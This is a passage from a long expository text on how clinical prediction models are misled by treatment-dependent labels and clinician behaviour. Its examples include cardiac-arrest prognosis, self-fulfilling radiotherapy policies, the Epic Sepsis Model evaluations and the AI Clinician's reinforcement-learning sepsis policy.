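The specialists' estimates were the only information about the withdrawn patients' chances that didn't come from the log. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) used estimates from the same panel to study how to judge a model when many of the outcomes are unknowable. It covered 2,497 comatose patients from one hospital's cardiac-arrest registry. Of these, 1,068 were "certain" cases with a usable outcome, and 726 of them recovered. Of the 1,429 "uncertain" cases, 867 followed withdrawal of life support. The other 562 involved organ failure or another cardiac arrest, which prevented doctors from finding out whether the patient's brain would have recovered.

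Shen and colleagues scored the two sets of patients separately. For certain cases they used AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. For uncertain cases they measured the average distance between the model's probability and the average of the experts' estimates. They then trained a neural network to reduce

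error on certain cases + λ × (squared distance from the experts on uncertain cases).

A larger λ gives the experts more influence. A second setting, w, multiplies the weight of certain cases in which the patient did badly, and this lowers the predictions. The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two settings and compared the results with standard methods such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

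| Model | AUROC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| XGBoost, uncertain cases counted as failures | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| XGBoost, uncertain cases given the experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, certain cases only (w = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
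| Neural network, moderate use of experts (w = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong use of experts (w = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUROC hardly changes across the models in the table, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have no reason to prefer one. But the models trained only on the certain cases gave uncertain patients probabilities about 40 percentage points away from the experts' estimates, usually more optimistic. Models that came closer to the experts' estimates gave worse probabilities for the certain cases. Shen and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between the two sets of patients, which the usual tests don't measure.

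The trade-off is probably real, but the neural-network figures make it look larger than it needs to be. About 68% of the certain patients recovered, so a model that gave all of them a 68% chance of recovery would have a Brier score of about 0.218. Both networks that used the experts scored worse. Much of this poor performance probably comes from w rather than the experts. With w at 32, the network trains as if only about 6% of certain patients had recovered, so its probabilities for them are bound to be far too low. XGBoost used the experts' average without this weighting, and its Brier score rose only from 0.120 to 0.173.

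Some of the remaining loss in performance may come from the short list of inputs, which covered basic facts about the patient, the arrest and the early examination. With so few inputs, a patient who recovered can have the same features as one whom the experts considered hopeless, and a model could distinguish them with better inputs. Shen and colleagues deliberately kept the list short, and report that adding data on drugs that support blood pressure improved performance in preliminary tests.

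Distance from the experts' estimates is also a weak test of whether a model has avoided the original error. XGBoost came closer to the experts when it counted every uncertain patient as a failure (0.140) than when it learned from the experts' own averages (0.164). The same was true of the two other standard methods in the study. Most of the experts' estimates were 1% or less, so a model can get close to them on average by giving every patient a low chance. A hospital that relied on this measure could choose a model built on the assumption that every withdrawal was correct. The strongly aligned network had a similar fault, since it lowered its estimates even for patients to whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

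The experts' estimates are uncertain too. All the experts put the chance at or below 1% for 518 of the uncertain patients, and all put it above 1% for 225. For the remaining 686, or 48%, they disagreed about whether it was above 1%. Their clinical experience also comes from hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they may share some of the pessimism that the estimates are meant to correct. Shen and colleagues don't claim that the estimates are true probabilities. They did recalculate the distances using the bottom or middle of each band instead of the top, and the comparison between models stayed the same.

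Few hospitals could collect such labels routinely. The panel produced 4,345 estimates in one-hour sessions that each covered about four patients, which implies more than 1,000 hours of specialists' time. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting what developers can know, such as how experts judged similar patients or whether they agreed. This is another change of target, like those in the care-management study. A model that predicted disagreement could prompt a second opinion before a family decides, which seems a safer and more modest use of the panel's work than predicting a single probability of recovery.

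### How a harmful model can look more accurate

In both conditions, the log was misleading as training data. A model can also change the outcomes that a hospital later uses to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, and the model predicts a lower chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital then stops giving them ECMO, so their survival may get worse. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on such patients.

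Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model would pass the usual check on how well it ranks patients. Their main example is also hypothetical. A cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It decides to treat only the patients with the best chance of living another six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit and giving it to patients who gain nothing from it.

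The paper gives no numbers for this, so the ones here are hypothetical. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
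| After the model: only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the favourable group and the share of deaths that were in the unfavourable group, as the 2023 preprint of the paper shows. Before the change, these shares are 60 of 100 survivors and 60 of 100 deaths, so AUROC is 0.60. After the change, they are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so AUROC is 0.71. The model appears to have improved, although 20 more patients have died within six months.

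AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. Whether the policy does harm depends on how radiotherapy affects the patients who lose it, not on the model's accuracy on historical data, so even a successful test at another hospital would not show that the policy helps. In their work on comparing groups, Pfohl and colleagues state that ranking patients by risk would be justified if predicted risk and the effect of treatment rose and fell together, which they don't in the radiotherapy example.

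Treatment can also make a good model look bad. Suppose a clinic starts using a drug that prevents heart attacks, and gives it only to patients whom a model rates as high-risk. If heart attacks in the high-risk group fall from 20 to 12 per 100 patients, while the low-risk group stays at 5, the model's AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.61. If the clinic withdrew the model because of this drop, it would be giving up a real benefit to its patients.

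Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, three facts are enough to tell the cases apart: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and whether AUROC rose or fell. Under these policies, the hospital treats the patients with the higher predicted probability of the outcome.

| Predicted outcome | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
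|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Good, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

This works because only one group's treatment changes, so any change in AUROC must come from that group. It relies on the strong assumptions that treatment, outcome and the patient feature each have only two values, that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and now follows the model's threshold exactly, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real decisions about life support violate several of these assumptions, since doctors were already continuing it for some patients and withdrawing it from others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated policies to future work, and recommend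 the table only for investigating models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper evaluation.

They also ran simulations to test whether harmful models of this kind arise only under unusual conditions. Even in settings where the treatment helped on average, some harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1, and the treatment effects didn't have to be extreme. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can occur under ordinary conditions but not how often it does. The closest real practice the paper describes is in small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The paper doesn't show that this practice has harmed anyone.

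### What calibration can reveal

A hospital could check calibration as well as ranking. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, this check would catch the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% now survive. Medical studies report calibration much less often than AUROC, so a hospital could easily miss the change.

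Passing the check doesn't show that a model is useful, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in every group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it didn't affect the outcome. A calibrated prediction equals the group's old outcome rate, so it stays correct only if that rate hasn't changed. If the model had saved lives, its predictions would now be too pessimistic.

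The paper concludes that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because it considers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated, but the patients would have avoided the side effects. The proof also assumes that everyone in a group gets the same treatment. Doctors might instead follow the model for only some of the patients with the same score, and the resulting benefits and harms could cancel out.

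A loss of calibration is also not necessarily a fault to correct. At the clinic that started giving the heart drug, the model would predict 20 heart attacks per 100 high-risk patients when only 12 now occur. The usual response is to update the model on recent data. If the clinic did so without recording who received the drug, the new model would underestimate these patients' risk without treatment, just as the pneumonia models did for patients with asthma.

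## Sepsis alerts that learned from doctors' suspicion

In the pneumonia and cardiac-arrest records, doctors' decisions changed the outcomes that models learned to predict. Doctors' decisions also make up much of models' input. A test order, for instance, enters the record before the result does, so it can reveal a doctor's worry before anyone knows whether the worry was justified.

### What a test order reveals

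*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured how much information the orders carry, using 272 kinds of laboratory test and the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), whether the test was ordered was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of the 233, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

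The time of the order also predicted survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill. Most night-time tests are also done on inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference.

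The researchers then compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing (the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test). Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. Each model used only one kind of test, so this doesn't show that timing would beat a full set of laboratory results.

Agniel and colleagues argue that these patterns are useful information, not noise. That seems right for forecasting, and nurses' charting can similarly help warn of trouble. But a researcher who overlooks informative measurement can mistake hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in critically ill patients' blood sugar that arose at least partly because sicker patients were tested more often.

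The problem is more serious for an alert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are developing a dangerous infection. Doctors order a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, for 80 of these patients and for 90 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested gives tested patients a 47% risk and untested patients a 2.4% risk. Its AUROC is 0.85, which would be respectable in a published study, although the model uses no measurements of the patients' bodies. It also puts the 20 infected patients whom the doctors missed at the bottom of the list, although they most needed an alert. Before the doctors order any tests, the model gives everyone the same score and its AUROC is 0.5.

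### Predicting outcomes from the first day's charges

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a real model could perform using information of this kind. They used data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The model's inputs were demographics, details available on arrival, and items charged during the first day, such as a chest X-ray, two blood cultures or a dose of heparin. The charges show what staff did but don't include test results or vital signs.

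The researchers compared this model with published models that used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe these results as close, which is fair for long stays and readmissions but less so for deaths. With an AUROC of 0.89 for deaths, the model ranks the wrong patient higher in 11% of pairs, more than twice the full-record model's 5%.

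The comparison was also not controlled. The full-record models came from two hospitals and had 24 hours of data. The charges model covered hundreds of hospitals and had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. The gap might have been smaller under equal conditions.

The paper suggests more broadly that models with similar accuracy may be inferring doctors' intentions. Its experiment shows that doctors' actions alone can predict these outcomes fairly well. It doesn't show that a full-record model depends on those actions, because orders and vital signs both reflect illness, and a model given only vital signs might have done about as well. The charges model is still a useful benchmark. If a new model with access to laboratory results can't beat it, a hospital has little reason to think the new model's predictions will give doctors new information.

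Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also describe how such a model could mislead a doctor. A doctor might order a test for a condition with a poor outlook and rule the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because of the order. The doctor may then investigate the high rating, adding more orders to the record.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment improves survival, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals have wanted software to warn them sooner. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

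The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a logistic regression trained on data from three health care organisations. It gave each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic recommended that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who evaluated the model, pointed out that this trained it to predict the sepsis clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would normally have no sepsis bill, and so would have been labelled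 as free of sepsis in the training data.

The model also took clinicians' behaviour as an input. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that it covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The researchers defined sepsis by criteria closer to those of American health agencies, and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model sent an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert. Jercich's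 *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Epic disputed the findings. Singh thought Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis and its onset in a way that mattered less to patients and hospitals. As with the care-management score, Epic's figures measured how well the model predicted its own target.

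### Counting only the predictions made before doctors acted

In the 2021 figure, the model still got credit for some patients whom doctors were already treating, because doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, separated those cases. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria.

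They then took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than chance. Excluding scores after a blood culture order reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding scores after an order for fluids left it at 0.61. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so we would expect this pattern if the model was picking up their suspicion. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) leads with the blood-culture figure, which is somewhat higher than the result for all four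 orders together.

A comparison by Kamran and colleagues suggests that copying clinicians' suspicion does not explain the whole fall in the Epic model's AUROC. They built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15 between the same two points. More than half of the Epic model's loss could therefore have come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis earlier with less data. The remaining 0.06 is better evidence that the model relied on what clinicians did.

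The way the researchers scored patients may also help explain why the AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. Half the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the typical stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If the researchers counted scores from the whole stay for patients without sepsis, those patients had many more chances to reach a high maximum score.

The model still failed as an early warning, and it makes little difference to a hospital that wants to find sepsis before its doctors do whether the model copied them or had too little early data. Other hospitals had similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, where the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began. The Hospitalist reported on a study presented at a medical conference in which many alerts came after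 doctors had already ordered antibiotics.

The ranking could also do harm. If nurses and doctors respond to the highest scores first, they will spend time on patients already getting antibiotics, while the model gives low scores to patients whose sepsis no one has noticed. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could divert staff and lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but they did not measure either effect.

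### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ failure and suspected infection. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, and that doctors from leading health care organisations had helped it choose the new definition.

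The results for the first version are now mostly of historical interest, though many hospitals were slow to replace it. Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four American health systems. It repeated the test using only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The table also gives the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, and how far ahead of clinicians the model was in the cases it caught.

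| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Flagged patients with sepsis | Median lead over clinicians | Median stay without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours | 0.7 days |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours | 1.0 days |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours | 0.2 days |
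| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours | 0.2 days |

The second version is a real improvement. Its AUROC barely falls when the test excludes scores produced after clinicians acted, and it did better than the first version on the same patients at every site. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as a predictor among the first version's likely faults, and they say the second addressed earlier concerns about method. Its inputs still include some clinician behaviour, such as procedures and the medicines patients receive.

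The high AUROCs are also partly due to the mix of patients. Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, while the 2026 study included everyone who came to the emergency department, most of whom go home within hours. Those patients rarely have sepsis, and a short visit gives them few chances to get a high score. The two health systems with the shortest visits had the highest AUROCs. Even the first version reached 0.84 at one site in the 2026 study.

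*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect. The study ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department. Ranking admitted patients with sepsis above these patients raises the model's overall AUROC, although doctors can usually make that distinction without help.

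Alerts were live at the four health systems in the 2026 study. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, it would have made its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues thought this effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and the old one had already been sending alerts. The silent test at Mass General Brigham supports their view, because the model also did well there, where clinicians never saw the scores.

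Dutta and colleagues also excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. For Sepsis-3, excluding scores that followed an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference, but excluding those that followed the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were compared. The fall in AUROC is therefore hard to interpret, but it is a reason for hospitals to check lactate orders separately.

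The new target still depends on suspicion. To count as a Sepsis-3 case in these records, a patient must have a culture order, antibiotics and failing organs. If no one suspects an infection, the patient counts as free of sepsis in both training and testing. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study leaves out sepsis that was never treated. The "before clinicians acted" figures therefore show that the model can predict doctors' suspicions a few hours ahead, but not whether it finds the patients whom doctors never suspect.

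The model also needs a blood count to work well early. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet. At Michigan, this rule excluded 30.1% of cases from the evaluation, because those patients met the sepsis criteria before the model had a usable score.

A few hours' warning may also be less useful than it seems. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts the Sepsis-3 time perfectly could still be late by these clinicians' standards, so the lead over clinicians' own orders is the more useful measure, although it covers only the cases that the model caught.

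### Workload, antibiotics and deaths

The second version still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of cases at Mass General Brigham, staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients for each one with sepsis. The first version required about as many assessments per case in the 2021 study but caught only a third of cases, although the patient groups differed.

These figures count each patient once, using the highest score. A nurse sees a new score every 15 minutes, and most are less informative than the highest one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version both ways in 31,951 hospitalisations. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they counted patients and 0.62 when they counted individual scores, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. Wong and colleagues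 found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. These studies estimated workload from scores, and none timed staff's work.

There is little direct evidence of how the alerts affect patients. The most favourable comes from MetroHealth's randomised study of the first version in its emergency department. When clinicians and pharmacists received the alerts, patients with suspected sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that an Epic spokesperson cited published benefits of this kind in reply to Kamran and colleagues.

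The two findings are compatible. Kamran and colleagues found that the model could not identify sepsis before clinicians suspected it. But an alert can still help if a doctor suspects sepsis and is slow to order the antibiotics, or if the pharmacist doesn't yet know that they are urgent. The alert then helps by speeding up a decision, and a simpler reminder triggered by the lactate order might work about as well. The study took place in one emergency department, and its result may not apply to hospital wards. Another study of the first version, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

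There is even less evidence about how the second version affects patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they call for research on the question. Dutta and colleagues could not measure any effect because no clinician saw the scores. It is also unclear how many patients receive unnecessary antibiotics because of false alarms. There is good evidence that the second version ranks patients better than the first, but very little that it saves lives.

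### Old test results in a Swiss intensive care unit

A model can also learn from the absence of an order. BEACON, a model at the University Hospital of Bern, warns intensive care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded its inputs and outputs during a pilot with 212 patients. They used MedLog, their system for logging each prediction a medical model makes.

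The researchers looked at predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the score should have been high. They grouped these predictions by the time since the patient's last lactate test. The average score was 0.18 when the test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

In intensive care, doctors test lactate often when they are worried and leave long gaps when a patient seems stable. Most patients with long gaps probably are stable, so a model trained on these records learns to associate a long gap with low risk. This works until a patient deteriorates without anyone noticing. Its risk score then stays low because nobody has ordered a test, and a doctor who sees the low score may feel less need to order one.

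Noori and colleagues compared predictions for different patients at different times, rather than varying only the age of the test. Patients with old tests probably looked healthier in other ways too, which could explain part of the fall from 0.18 to 0.01. The low average does show that the model was of almost no use for the patients whom doctors had stopped checking. But 0.01 wasn't necessarily the wrong probability for everyone with an old test, because even a well-calibrated model will give low scores to some patients who later deteriorate.

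BEACON's developers anticipated the problem and tested for it before deployment. They altered the test data so that measurements came at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had labelled any moment with a missing lactate or blood pressure measurement as "ambiguous" and excluded it from both training and testing. This was understandable, because high lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure, and they could not be sure of a patient's condition without a measurement. But it also removed the moments when test results were old, which they needed to check and which the model still had to score once it was in use.

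BEACON's alarms may also change the testing that its scores depend on. In the pilot, patients had a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves. If the alarms did prompt the tests, patients with high scores would get new results and more accurate scores, while patients with low scores would not.

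## Learning sepsis treatment from intensive-care records

In intensive care, doctors give most patients with severe sepsis intravenous fluids, and many also need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors often disagree about how much of each to give, and when. Several groups have tried to find better doses with reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the sequence of actions that produces the largest total reward. Letting such a program experiment on patients would be unsafe, so it learns from records of treatments that doctors have already given.

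The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its reward was survival, so it avoided the care-management algorithm's problem of optimising the wrong quantity. But it still had to learn from the log which treatments helped patients survive, and the log is poor evidence of that.

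### How the AI Clinician chose doses

The researchers built the system from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables, and used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 states, or groups with similar measurements. The possible actions were the 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. In training, the system received a reward only at the end of each record, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

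The program counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. From these counts it calculated the value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)].

The sum runs over possible next states s′. T is the probability of reaching s′, R is the reward on arrival, V is the reward expected from there on, and γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program began with random recommendations, calculated their values, switched each state to its best action, and repeated these last two steps until the recommendations stopped changing. The final recommendations are called a policy.

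On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients at the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's, and rose as the doses differed more. Both results are retrospective, and the doctors never saw the policy's recommendations.

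The first result looks implausibly good. If a share m of patients die, the average reward before discounting is 100(1 − 2m), so a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% would die, compared with actual hospital mortality of 16.4% in those records. Halving deaths by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, given that the paper notes that new treatments in the field had failed for a decade or more.

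### Why survival is not a safe enough reward

Hidden confounding is the most basic problem. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded state, but 50 of them look worse in a way that nobody records. Doctors give a high dose of vasopressor to 40 of these 50 and to 10 of the others. The high dose cuts mortality from 60% to 40% in the worse group and from 15% to 10% in the other. Yet 17 of the 50 patients who get the high dose die, compared with 12 of the 50 who don't. A program trained on these records to maximise survival would learn to withhold the high dose.

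The AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor overall, so it didn't make this mistake across all its recommendations, but confounding can bias recommendations in either direction. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that no test on the data can rule out confounding.

Treatments that doctors rarely try cause a related problem. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied a standard algorithm to sepsis records from the same Boston database. Three of the co-authors had helped develop the AI Clinician. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records contained almost no cases of such patients going untreated,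 the algorithm's estimates favoured minimal treatment as potentially better than aggressive treatment, which had known bad results.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. That helps, but five is a small number. If 40% of patients die under some treatment, five in a row will still survive 8% of the time, and a program that picks the best-looking action in each of 750 states will find many such runs by chance. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later defended the work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, offering as reassurance that doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third of the total, doctors had taken it 5% of the time or less.

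The states are somewhat arbitrary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies matched the first one on just 26% of treatment choices. A patient's recommended dose could therefore depend on the starting point used for the clustering.

Four-hour steps can also obscure cause and effect. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure collapses, who gets a vasopressor and who recovers, all within one step. The summary of that step can show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the program may learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

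Finally, the reward is sparse. A patient may go through as many as 20 treatment decisions, but the program receives only one outcome at the end, so it is hard to tell which decision mattered. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system along the way for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski and colleagues replied that in several trials, treatments that improved short-term measurements had led to worse survival. Rewarding blood pressure would make learning easier, but blood pressure is a proxy, so this would bring back the problem that a survival reward was meant to avoid.

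### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how patients would fare under one policy from records made under another. The AI Clinician's headline figure came from a common version, importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight:

w = Π [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)].

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient got at step t, π₀ is the probability that doctors would choose it, and the product runs over all steps. Patients count for more if their treatment resembled what the new policy would choose. If the policy recommends exactly one action per state, a single action that differs from its recommendation makes the patient's weight zero and removes the patient from the estimate.

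Few patients receive the recommended action at every step. If doctors choose it with probability 0.2 at each of 10 steps, the chance of a complete match is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million courses of treatment. At that rate, the expected number of matches among the 79,073 admissions used for testing is 0.008.

Real records do contain some, because doctors' choices are more regular than that, especially for patients who need little treatment. But these patients are unusual. In the analysis by Gottesman and colleagues, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a usable weight on average, and they stayed for 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a usable weight.

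Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation once counts about 2,400 times less than if the doctor had followed it, assuming doctors were equally likely to choose either action. The estimate therefore still depends mostly on the few patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations.

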